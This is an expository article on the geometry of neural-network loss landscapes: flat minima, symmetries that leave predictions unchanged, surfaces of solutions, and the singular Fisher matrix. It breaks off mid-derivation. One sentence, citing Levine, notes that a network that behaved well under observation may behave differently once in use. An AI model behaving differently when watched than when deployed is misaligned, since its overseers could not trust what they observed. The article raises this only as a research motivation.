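# Flat minima, singular Fisher matrices and the geometry of neural-network loss landscapes

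## Networks, loss and the puzzle of good generalisation

The *loss landscape* of a neural network is the surface that shows how badly the network fits its training data for every setting of its adjustable numbers. Training moves the network downhill on this surface until it reaches a low point. In large networks the low points are rarely isolated, and they join into curves and higher-dimensional surfaces along which the adjustable numbers change but the predictions stay the same. Since the 1990s researchers have argued that the shape of the landscape around a low point, especially its flatness, is related to how well the network performs on new data. Parts of that argument are settled mathematics, while others rest on experiments or are still disputed.

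### Parameters, predictions and loss

A neural network turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result. The entries of these matrices and vectors are the network's *parameters*, or weights. Together they form a list w, which is a point in *parameter space*, a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Each point determines a function f(x, w), and the rule that assigns functions to points is the *parameter-function map*.

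One of the smallest networks with more than one layer is f(x) = abx, which has a single weight in each of two layers and no nonlinearity. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, chose this model for an experiment because its parameter space is a plane, so one can draw everything that happens during training. The predictions depend on a and b only through the slope c = ab, so setting a = 1 and b = 2 gives the same function, 2x, as setting a = 4 and b = ½. Different weights can also give the same function in large networks, on a far larger scale.

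A network's raw output usually has to be converted into a prediction. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, writes the full model as a conditional probability distribution p(y | f(x, w)), which assigns a probability to every possible answer y given the input x. A classifier with ten classes produces ten scores, which the softmax function converts into ten positive numbers that sum to one. For a numerical target, the usual choice is a bell curve centred on f(x, w) with fixed variance σ².

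This view supplies a natural measure of error. The *training loss* is the average, over the n training examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ, w))

A prediction that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.01 adds about 4.6. With the bell curve, the formula reduces to the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Treating predictions as distributions also lets us use the Fisher matrix to measure how much they change when the parameters change.

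The *test loss* is the same average over examples that were not used in training. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out the standard framework for comparing training and test performance, which assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The aim is low error over that whole distribution, but nobody can compute this error, so the test set is used to estimate it. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the error over the distribution and the training error. A small gap is not enough, since a classifier that guesses at random does equally badly on training and test data. Here, a network generalises well if it fits the training data and also has low test error.

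Training itself is mostly *gradient descent*. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where η is the *learning rate*. Take f(x) = abx with one training example, x = 1 and y = 2, and the loss (2 − ab)²/2. At a = b = 1 the loss is 0.5 and both derivatives are −1, so a step with η = 0.1 leads to a = b = 1.1, and the slope rises from 1 to 1.21. Now start at a = 2, b = ½ instead. The function is the same and so is the loss, but the derivatives are −0.5 and −2. The same step leads to a = 2.05, b = 0.7, and the slope rises to about 1.44. Two networks with identical predictions have come apart after one step on identical data, because gradient descent acts on the weights and not on the function.

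Computing the full gradient over a large dataset is slow. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch, which makes each step faster to compute and adds noise to its direction.

### Bowls, valleys and the Hessian

At a minimum in the interior of parameter space the gradient is zero, so the first derivatives carry no information about the surroundings. The second derivatives do. The *Hessian* H is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. For a small move δ away from a minimum w*,

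L(w* + δ) ≈ L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian's eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ raises the loss by about ½κt².

Three surfaces over a plane with coordinates u and v illustrate the main cases. The surface ½(u² + v²) is a round bowl, with both eigenvalues equal to 1. The surface ½(100u² + v²) is a stretched bowl, with eigenvalues 100 and 1. Moving 0.1 from the minimum along u raises the loss as much as moving 1 along v, so the points below any given height form a long, thin ellipse. The surface ½u² is a valley with a flat floor. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and moving any distance along v leaves the loss unchanged.

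A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian does not by itself prove that the loss is constant in that direction. The surface ½u² + v⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin as the valley ½u², because the Hessian captures only second-order behaviour. With the v⁴ term, however, the origin is an isolated minimum. The loss rises along v, but near the origin it rises more slowly than any quadratic would.

The loss landscape of f(x) = abx is a valley with a curved floor. For a single example, the loss (y − abx)²/2 is zero wherever ab = y/x, and Barrett and Dherin point out that these points form a hyperbola in the plane of a and b. With many examples, the squared error depends on the weights only through their product, c = ab. It is lowest at the slope c* = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², so every point with ab = c* is a minimum. Extra data can shift the hyperbola but cannot shorten it, because the two weights have one more degree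 of freedom than the functions they compute. If the best slope is zero, the minima instead form a cross made up of the two coordinate axes.

A minimum is *flat* if sizeable changes to the parameters barely raise the training loss, and *sharp* if small changes raise it a lot. *Sharpness* is any number that measures this, such as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or the sum of its eigenvalues. In most networks, the loss curves strongly in some directions and hardly at all in many others, so different measures can rank two minima differently.

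### Why counting parameters explains nothing

The traditional worry about large models is that they *overfit*. A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce every random detail of its training data and still fail to predict new data. Classical learning theory makes this precise through the *capacity* of a class of functions, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data. If the capacity is small relative to the number of examples, then with high probability every function in the class has a training error close to its true error. For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights, and for modern architectures the resulting bounds on true error are too loose to be informative.

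Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed a wide gap between theory and practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same architecture, optimiser and settings. The runs below used no *regularisers*, the usual methods for reducing overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Inception and AlexNet, both used here in reduced versions, are convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The other two are fully connected networks.

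| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. When trained on random labels, they memorised them almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, because random labels have no pattern to learn. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

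The network was the same size in both conditions, so size cannot explain the difference between 85.75% and 9.78%. Size also does not explain the differences within the third column, where the network with the most parameters scores far below both convolutional networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment undermines a natural defence of the classical view, which is that gradient descent reaches only a small and well-behaved part of the functions that the architecture can express. If the reachable functions had low capacity, training on random labels would have ended with a high training error, showing that the fit was worthless.

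A network far smaller than Inception could also have fit the random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. They use d weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same spot. Just before each projected input they place a hinge, a point where a piecewise linear function can change slope. Working from left to right, they can then choose the n slopes so that the function passes through each label in turn. The experiment used CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, for which 2n + d is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

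A model with fewer parameters can also have more capacity. The family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that its capacity is infinite in the classical sense. The model abx can express only straight lines through the origin, even though it has two parameters.

Wilson accepts that the parameter count is a poor proxy for complexity but denies that the random-label result is mysterious or special to neural networks. A polynomial of order 150 behaves similarly if the fitting procedure penalises high-order terms more heavily than low-order ones. It can pass through pure noise, yet it fits simple data with a simple curve. Wilson concludes that a model may contain any number of bad solutions as long as something favours the good ones. Wilson also observes that many large language models do not have more parameters than data points, so an explanation that requires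 more parameters than data would not apply to them. Level valleys can occur without this surplus of parameters, as in abx, where the valley remains however much data is added.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a large network as having astronomically many settings that fit the training examples perfectly but give wildly different outputs on other inputs. Training ends at one of these settings, and how it selects that one remains to be explained. The selection matters to Levine because a network that behaved well under observation may behave differently in use, depending on which solution training found.

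### From null directions to generalisation

One family of answers is based on the geometry of the loss landscape. The argument is that the landscape has many null directions and therefore large flat regions, that flat regions correspond to simple models, and that simple models generalise well. A *null direction* is a direction in parameter space along which the predictions do not change to first order, either on all inputs or only on the training inputs. For example, at any point on the hyperbola in the abx model, the direction tangent to the curve is null on all inputs.

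The step from null directions to large regions relies on how volume scales in high dimensions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that a minimum twice as wide along each of N parameters occupies 2ᴺ times the volume. In a network with a million parameters, widening a minimum by even 1% in each direction multiplies its volume by a number with more than 4,300 digits. But a null direction is a property of a single point, and it doesn't determine how far one can follow it before the loss rises or how steeply the loss rises in the remaining directions.

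In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed a link between flatness and simplicity in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They reasoned that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than those at a sharp one, and so take fewer bits to describe.

Researchers disagree about whether simplicity then leads to good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions. They know of no comparable result for the simplicity of an individual function, which also varies with the language used to describe it. Wilson disagrees, citing bounds under which the true error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the compressed size of the trained network. One such bound guarantees, with at least 95% confidence, an error of no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions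 of parameters. These bounds are proven for any compression method fixed before seeing the data, but they do not explain why trained networks can be compressed by that method, which the geometric account would have to do.

The chain also needs a claim about training, because a region that gradient descent never reaches cannot explain how trained networks behave. Fan and colleagues therefore separate two assumptions. The *flat minima hypothesis* holds that solutions generalise better if perturbing their parameters raises the training loss only a little. The *volume hypothesis* holds that training tends to find a solution with probability proportional to the volume of the region around it. Either could be true without the other, since training might favour large regions whose solutions generalise badly, or flat solutions might generalise well but be hard to find.

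## Why many parameter directions leave predictions unchanged

The *Jacobian* J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, with one column for each parameter and one row for each output value on each input. A small parameter change δ changes the outputs by Jδ to first order, so δ is null on a set of inputs exactly when Jδ = 0 in the rows for those inputs.

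For f(x) = abx, the Jacobian row for input x is (bx, ax). The direction (a, −b) is null on every input because bx·a − ax·b = 0. At a = 1, b = 2, a straight step in this direction to (1 + t, 2 − 2t) changes the slope from 2 to 2 − 2t², so the predictions change only at second order in t. To keep the function exactly the same, the parameters must follow the hyperbola ab = 2. At the origin, both entries of the row are zero, so every direction is null, but a step to (t, t) still changes the slope from 0 to t².

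A more realistic example is a small image classifier that takes the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 greyscale image, passes them through 128 hidden neurons and produces ten scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. The first layer has 784 × 128 + 128 = 100,480 parameters and the second has 128 × 10 + 10 = 1,290, which makes 101,770 in all.

### Exact symmetries of the architecture

The hidden neurons use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which is the function max(0, z). It passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. For a neuron with incoming weights w, bias β and outgoing weights v, it follows that

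(v/c) · ReLU(c(w·x + β)) = v · ReLU(w·x + β)

Differentiating at c = 1 gives the null direction (w, β, −v), which has the same form as (a, −b) in the two-parameter model. Each hidden neuron gives one such direction, so the classifier has 128 of them, and each is null on every input.

How much of this freedom a network has depends on its nonlinearity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known cases. With no nonlinearity, one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers, so a hidden layer of width h has h² null directions. The model abx is the case h = 1. With the S-shaped function tanh, only a change of sign passes through the neuron, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A sign cannot change gradually, so this symmetry gives tanh networks equivalent copies but no null directions.

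Reordering the neurons of a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged. The 128 hidden neurons can be ordered in 128! ways, about 4 × 10²¹⁵. But these orderings are a finite distance apart in parameter space, and the settings between them generally compute different functions, so reordering doesn't create a direction along which predictions stay the same.

Softmax adds more null directions. Adding the same constant to all ten scores multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Raising all ten output biases equally has this effect. Raising all ten outgoing weights of one hidden neuron equally does too, since every score then shifts by the same multiple of that neuron's activation. This gives 129 directions, one for the biases and one for each of the 128 hidden neurons. The rescalings bring the total to 257 directions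 that are null on all inputs. Few others are possible. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no symmetries beyond rescaling and reordering, unless two neurons switch on along the same boundary.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have much larger symmetries. In an attention head, a matrix W_Q turns the vector x at one position of the text into a query, and a matrix W_K turns the vector y at another position into a key. The inner product of the two is a score for how strongly the first position draws on the second. For any invertible matrix A,

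(A W_Q x)ᵀ (A⁻ᵀ W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ W_K y = (W_Q x)ᵀ (W_K y)

so the scores stay the same when the query matrix changes by A and the key matrix by its inverse transpose. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends the identity to queries and keys with biases, and points out that the softmax over the scores ignores a constant shift here too. A consequence is that the key bias in a plain attention head has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score that a given query produces.

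The head then uses the softmax weights to mix value vectors, and an output matrix acts on the mixture. Both steps are linear in the value vectors, so multiplying the value matrix by a second invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse leaves the head's output unchanged. In a head with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values, each of the two invertible matrices has 64² = 4,096 free entries.

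Details of the architecture can remove much of this freedom. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position in the text. The matrix A must then commute with all these rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that this leaves only a separate rotation and scaling of each two-dimensional plane, which gives 64 dimensions of freedom instead of 4,096. The value-output side keeps its full freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to find a basis in which a model's weights are easier to store at low precision, and leaves the query-key side alone because too little freedom remains there.

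For some architectures, we know that the list of continuous symmetries is complete. In grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head and one value head, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that the two changes of basis in each group account for all the continuous symmetries, provided the matrices have full rank. For most architectures, the question is still open, according to Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026). In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, they train a second network to search for symmetries that nobody has derived by hand.

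### Idle and duplicated neurons

The symmetries above hold at nearly every parameter setting, but other null directions appear only where part of the network is redundant. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) studies these directions by examining ways to embed a narrow network in a wider one that computes the same function.

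Some parameters can change without affecting predictions when a surplus neuron's outgoing weights are all zero. The neuron then has no effect on the output, so in the classifier its 784 incoming weights and its bias can take any values. In matrix terms, when a column of the second layer is zero, the matching row of the first layer can take any values. The same happens in the two-parameter model when the best slope is zero, because b can take any value on the arm of the cross where a = 0.

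Duplicating a neuron also creates null directions. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, the output depends on their outgoing weights, v₁ and v₂, only through the sum v₁ + v₂. Adding a vector u to v₁ and subtracting it from v₂ therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input, which gives ten null directions in the classifier.

A ReLU neuron can also be *dead*, meaning that its input w·x + β is negative, and its output therefore zero, on every training example. A small change to its incoming weights or bias keeps the output at zero, and its outgoing weights only multiply that zero. Small changes to any of its 795 parameters therefore leave predictions on the training inputs unchanged, though a new image may still activate the neuron. The condition is stricter for a tanh neuron, whose output is zero everywhere only if its incoming weights and bias are all zero. Even then,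 a small change to them makes the output nonzero.

Fukumizu and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They fitted networks with five hidden neurons exactly to ten noisy data points, added inactive neurons, and then perturbed all the weights at random, repeating the trial 1,000 times. The error on new data grew with the number of surplus neurons in the tanh networks but not in the ReLU networks. They also proved that if some training error remains at a minimum of the narrow network, duplicating a neuron there gives, under fairly mild conditions, a saddle point of the wide network, from which the loss can still fall.

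Deeper ReLU networks have subtler redundancies, which *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) calls hidden symmetries. For example, if two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect. A later ReLU may also flatten out detail that earlier layers built, so the parameters responsible for it no longer affect the output.

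They measured how common this is by drawing 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures and estimating the rank of the Jacobian (the number of linearly independent rows) over a large sample of random inputs. The input and all hidden layers had the same width. At depth 4, the rank reached the maximum that rescaling allows in 25% of networks of width 5, 48% of width 10 and 66% of width 15. At depth 6, these shares fell to 1%, 3% and 5%. Most of the deeper networks therefore seem to have null directions beyond the standard ones before training starts, although a finite sample of inputs can only underestimate the rank.

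Parameter settings that compute the same function can have different numbers of null directions, as Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues showed in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022). In the abx model, for example, (0, 0) and (0, 3) both compute the zero function, but (0, 0) has two null directions and (0, 3) has one.

### More parameters than predictions

Most of the null directions that a large network has on its training set come instead from a shortage of constraints. If a network has N parameters and makes k free predictions on each of n examples, J has kn rows. Each row rules out at most one direction, so at least N − kn independent null directions remain.

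The classifier outputs ten probabilities per image, but they sum to one, so only nine are free. Its predictions on 1,000 training images therefore amount to 9,000 free numbers. Since the classifier has 101,770 parameters, at least 101,770 − 9,000 = 92,770 independent parameter directions, or 91%, are null on those images.

| Source of null directions in the classifier | Independent directions | Inputs on which they are null |
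|---|---|---|
| Rescaling hidden neurons | 128 | All |
| Shifting all ten scores together | 129 | All |
| A neuron with zero outgoing weights | 785 per neuron | All |
| A neuron that is off on every training image | 795 per neuron | Training only, in general |
| Only 1,000 training images | At least 92,770 in total | Training only, apart from those null on all inputs |

The rows overlap, and the last total includes the others. That total also depends heavily on the amount of data. Beyond 11,307 images, the free predictions outnumber the parameters, so comparing the two counts no longer guarantees any null directions. With the 60,000 images of the standard handwritten-digit training set, only symmetry and redundancy are certain to leave null directions. The same holds for the language models that Wilson describes, which have no more parameters than data points.

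### Same function, or only the same training predictions

Moving along a direction that is null on all inputs because of a symmetry changes the weights but not the function, so it cannot affect test error. In the classifier trained on 1,000 images with no redundant neurons, 257 of the 92,770 null directions are of this kind. The other 92,513 are null only on the training inputs, so moving along any of them changes predictions on some image outside the training set.

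A parameter change can leave a network's predictions on the training data unchanged but alter them on other inputs. One example is the two-neuron ReLU network f(x) = u₁ReLU(x) + u₂ReLU(x − 1), with a single training example, x = 2 and y = 4. The prediction at x = 2 is 2u₁ + u₂, so u₁ = 2, u₂ = 0 fits perfectly, and so does u₁ = 1, u₂ = 2. The direction (−1, 2) from the first setting to the second is null at x = 2, but moving between them raises the prediction at x = 3 from 6 to 7.

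In this example one neuron changes and the other compensates. Zhao and colleagues (2026) generalise this to H hidden neurons and k inputs, with k smaller than H. When the activations of some k neurons on those inputs form an invertible matrix, the other H − k neurons can change by any amount, and exactly one choice of outgoing weights for the k neurons restores the original outputs on all k inputs. With 100 training images, 28 of the classifier's neurons could change freely, which gives 28 × 795 = 22,260 free parameters.

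Real data can add null directions. If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the 128 weights leading from it are null on the training set. They also stay null on any test image with the same blank corner, and matter only for an unusual image with something drawn there. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports a similar pattern. For a randomly initialised network and a test set of handwritten digits, about 600 parameter directions had almost no effect on the predictions. When white-noise images replaced the digits, this cluster disappeared. So some directions that change the function as a whole may still have little effect on the inputs a network receives in practice, and distinguishing only between training inputs and all inputs is too coarse to capture them.

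Plain gradient descent does not move along these directions, because each step is a weighted sum of the rows of J for the training examples, and a null direction is perpendicular to all of them. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) points out that the gradient of the output on a test input can have a component outside the span of the training gradients, and that training updates cannot move the parameters along that component. The network's prediction on that input therefore depends partly on the initial parameters.

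### When the gradients on different inputs are dependent

Counting predictions gives only a lower bound on the number of null directions. The exact number on the training inputs is N minus the rank of J. Each row of J is the gradient of one output on one input, so there are extra null directions whenever these gradients are linearly dependent. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) proposes that this dependence usually arises because the network discards information that distinguishes its inputs.

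Suppose m inputs to a network with one output produce identical activations at some layer. The later layers then perform the same computation for each input, so the inputs' gradients agree in the coordinates of all later parameters and can differ only in those of earlier ones. If there are P earlier parameters, the m gradients span at most P + 1 dimensions, however large m is. ReLUs strengthen the effect because a neuron that is off passes no gradient back, which makes many of the earlier coordinates zero.

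If 100 of the classifier's 1,000 training images switch off all 128 hidden neurons, the probabilities for those images depend only on the ten output biases. The gradients of these probabilities then span nine dimensions instead of 900, which raises the guaranteed number of null directions from 92,770 to 93,661. The network also gives all 100 images the same probabilities, which fits the data well only if the images have the same label.

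A commenter on Hebbar's post replied that the link between rank and dimension is a standard theorem of differential geometry. The commenter added that discarding distinctions between inputs lowers the rank, but a low rank does not show that the network has discarded any. Hebbar asked whether another mechanism was plausible. Rescaling symmetry is one, as in the model abx. Its gradient on input xᵢ is xᵢ(b, a), so the gradients on any number of inputs lie on a single line and J has rank 1. But as long as a and b are not zero, different inputs have different hidden activations and outputs, so no information is lost.

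The rank can also fall when inputs don't merge completely. If the activations entering a layer span only r of their d dimensions across the training set, each neuron in that layer has d − r directions in which its incoming weights can change without changing the network's predictions on that set. The simplest example is pixels that are blank in every training image. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes work by Bushnaq and colleagues that identifies three main sources of degeneracy in trained networks: linear dependence among activations, linear dependence among the gradients passed backwards, and ReLUs that always fire together.

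Hebbar expected training to reach solutions with more null directions from a larger region of parameter space, other things being equal. But in the first experiments, on networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, the dimension of the solution surface was a poor predictor of which solution training found. In later runs, networks with more surplus parameters were less likely to end at a solution with extra null directions, perhaps because they had so many ordinary solutions.

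### From null directions to surfaces of solutions

The implicit function theorem gives a condition under which the null directions at separate points join into a surface. The n training errors f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ form a vector that is zero exactly when the loss is zero. If the rows of J are linearly independent at every zero-loss setting, these settings form a smooth surface of dimension N − n, whose tangent directions are the null directions on the training inputs. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for networks with smooth nonlinearities and more parameters than examples, an arbitrarily small change to the labels is always enough to meet this condition. With k outputs per example, the dimension becomes N − kn.

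In the two-parameter model, the solutions for the single example x = 1, y = 0 form the cross ab = 0, which is not smooth at the origin. Changing the label to 0.01 turns the cross into a smooth hyperbola of dimension 2 − 1 = 1, as the theorem predicts. The two examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on one line through the origin, so their solutions also form a hyperbola, although the formula gives dimension 2 − 2 = 0. If the second label becomes 4.01, no line through the origin fits both points and the solution set is empty, which the theorem permits. The theorem is therefore of little use for data whose regularities match the architecture exactly.

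Cooper also showed that, for a feedforward network with a smoothed version of ReLU, the surface is not empty when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. This is a demanding condition, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) conjectures that solutions exist at much smaller widths.

Surplus neurons can create a continuous set of global minima even with unlimited data. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) considers ReLU networks trained to match a target ReLU network, with all outgoing weights fixed at one. A network with the same number of neurons as the target, n, has n! isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the neurons. Adding one more neuron produces infinitely many, because for any α between 0 and 1, the outputs of two neurons with incoming weights αw and (1 − α)w add up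 to the output of a single target neuron with weights w.

A surface may still come in several pieces. The hyperbola ab = 2 has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative, and no path of solutions links them. Adding one hidden neuron removes the gap. The model is then f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the following path leads from a₁ = 1, b₁ = 2 to a₁ = −1, b₁ = −2 with the slope equal to 2 throughout:

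1. Start with a₂ = b₂ = 0. Since a₂ is zero, b₂ is free, so raise it to 2.
2. Lower a₁ from 1 to 0 while raising a₂ from 0 to 1.
3. Now a₁ is zero and b₁ is free, so change it from 2 to −2.
4. Lower a₁ from 0 to −1 while lowering a₂ from 1 back to 0, and then return b₂ to zero.

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) develops this idea for nonlinear networks. If the smallest network that fits the data is unique up to reordering its neurons, the reordered copies are separate points in parameter space. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that, for tanh networks, adding one neuron per layer is enough to join all these copies into a single connected surface.

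Experiments on trained networks provide similar evidence. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. each found that curves of low loss connect independently trained networks, which is called *mode connectivity*. *Linear mode connectivity* is stricter and requires low loss along the straight line between the two networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that researchers now usually reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before testing for linear mode connectivity.

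Continuous symmetry explains part of mode connectivity, since rescaling a network traces out a path of constant loss. But every network on such a path computes the same function, while two independently trained networks usually disagree on some test inputs. A path between them therefore has to use directions that leave predictions unchanged, or nearly so, only on the training set. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) illustrated this in *Don't Stop Me Yet* by fitting a network to seven points and then simulating a particle moving across the loss surface, with friction bringing it to rest at new minima. All the functions they sampled pass through the seven points but differ widely away from them.

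## How unchanged predictions make the Fisher matrix singular

The Jacobian shows which parameter changes leave a network's outputs unchanged, but it treats all other output changes alike. In a two-class problem, raising the score of one class by 0.1 can move its probability from 50% to 52.5%, or only from 99.9% to 99.91%. The *Fisher matrix* weights each output change by its effect on the predicted distribution. Its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the null directions. If any exist, several standard statistical tools fail.

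### Two definitions of one matrix

Let g = ∇ log p(y | f(x, w)) be the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the log-probability that the network gives to a label y. The Fisher matrix is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself:

F(w) = E[g gᵀ]

The expectation is over inputs x and labels y drawn from the network's own predictions for x. For a direction v, the number vᵀFv is the mean of (g·v)², so it measures how fast the log-probabilities change as the parameters move along v.

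The other definition uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the expected value of log(p/q) when p generates the labels. It is zero only if the distributions p and q are the same. For a small parameter change δ, the divergence from the old predictions to the new ones, averaged over inputs, is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The two definitions agree because probabilities sum to one at every parameter setting. When −log p(y | f(x, w + δ)) is expanded in powers of δ, the first-order term has expected value −E[g]·δ, which is zero because E[g] = Σ p · (∇p/p) = ∇Σp = 0. The second-order term contains the second derivative of log p, which equals ∇²p/p − g gᵀ. The expected value of ∇²p/p is ∇²Σp, which is also zero, so the expected second-order term is ½ δᵀE[g gᵀ]δ.

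Moving a distance t along an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix F with eigenvalue κ changes the predictions by a divergence of about ½κt². No eigenvalue can be negative, because vᵀFv is an average of squares for every vector v.

### From the Jacobian to the Fisher matrix

The parameters affect the predictions only through the outputs. By the chain rule, g = Jₓᵀs, where Jₓ contains the rows of the Jacobian for input x, and s is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the outputs. Averaging over labels gives

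F = E[Jₓᵀ Sₓ Jₓ]

where Sₓ = E[s sᵀ] is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution. For a bell curve with variance σ², Sₓ is simply 1/σ². For softmax, Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, write it as diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. With two classes, every entry of this matrix has size p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even prediction and about 0.001 for a prediction of 99.9%. A confident network can thus have a tiny Fisher matrix even if its Jacobian is large.

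Suppose that vᵀFv = 0. This number is an average of the nonnegative terms (Jₓv)ᵀSₓ(Jₓv), so each term must be zero. With Gaussian outputs, this means Jₓv = 0. With softmax, Jₓv may also change all the scores for an input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In both cases v is a null direction. Conversely, every null direction makes all the terms zero. Since F has no negative eigenvalues, vᵀFv = 0 exactly when Fv = 0, so the number of independent null directions is N minus the rank of F.

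For f(x) = abx with σ = 1, the Jacobian row is x(b, a), so

F = E[x²] × (b², ab; ab, a²)

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying this matrix by (a, −b) gives zero, as expected for the tangent to the hyperbola. The other eigenvector is (b, a), with eigenvalue E[x²](a² + b²).

Sun and Nielsen treat δᵀFδ as the squared length of a small step δ. In this geometry the hyperbola ab = 2 has length zero, since moving along it doesn't change the predictions. They call such a space *lightlike*, after the paths of light rays in relativity, which also have length zero.

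### The choice of inputs and labels

The Fisher matrix F depends on which inputs it is averaged over. In the earlier two-neuron network f(x) = u₁ReLU(x) + u₂ReLU(x − 1), moving the weights (u₁, u₂) in the direction v = (−1, 2) doesn't change the prediction at x = 2, so vᵀFv is zero if that is the only input. If the average covers x = 2 and x = 3 equally, vᵀFv rises to ½, because the prediction at x = 3 changes at rate 1.

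The *population* Fisher matrix averages over the whole input distribution, so its null space consists of the directions that are null on essentially every input. Averaging over only the training inputs can give a much larger null space. For the digit classifier trained on 1,000 images, that null space has at least 92,770 dimensions.

A third matrix, usually called the *empirical Fisher*, uses the observed labels yᵢ instead of labels drawn from the model. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warns that it is considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher matrix.

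The model abx with the single example x = 1, y = 2 shows how the empirical Fisher differs from the true one. The empirical Fisher is (2 − ab)² times the true Fisher. The two are equal at a = b = 1, but at a = b = 2 the empirical Fisher is four times as large. On the hyperbola ab = 2, where the fit is perfect, it is zero in every direction. Someone reading null directions from it there would conclude that no small move changes the prediction, although moving along (b, a) does.

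Terminology varies, and Sun and Nielsen call the Hessian of the training loss the "empirical Fisher". They advise checking whether a matrix depends on the observed inputs, the observed labels or both.

### How the Fisher matrix relates to the Hessian

The Hessian H of the training loss has two parts. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i and fₖ for the network's k-th output. Differentiating twice gives

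H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ(xᵢ)

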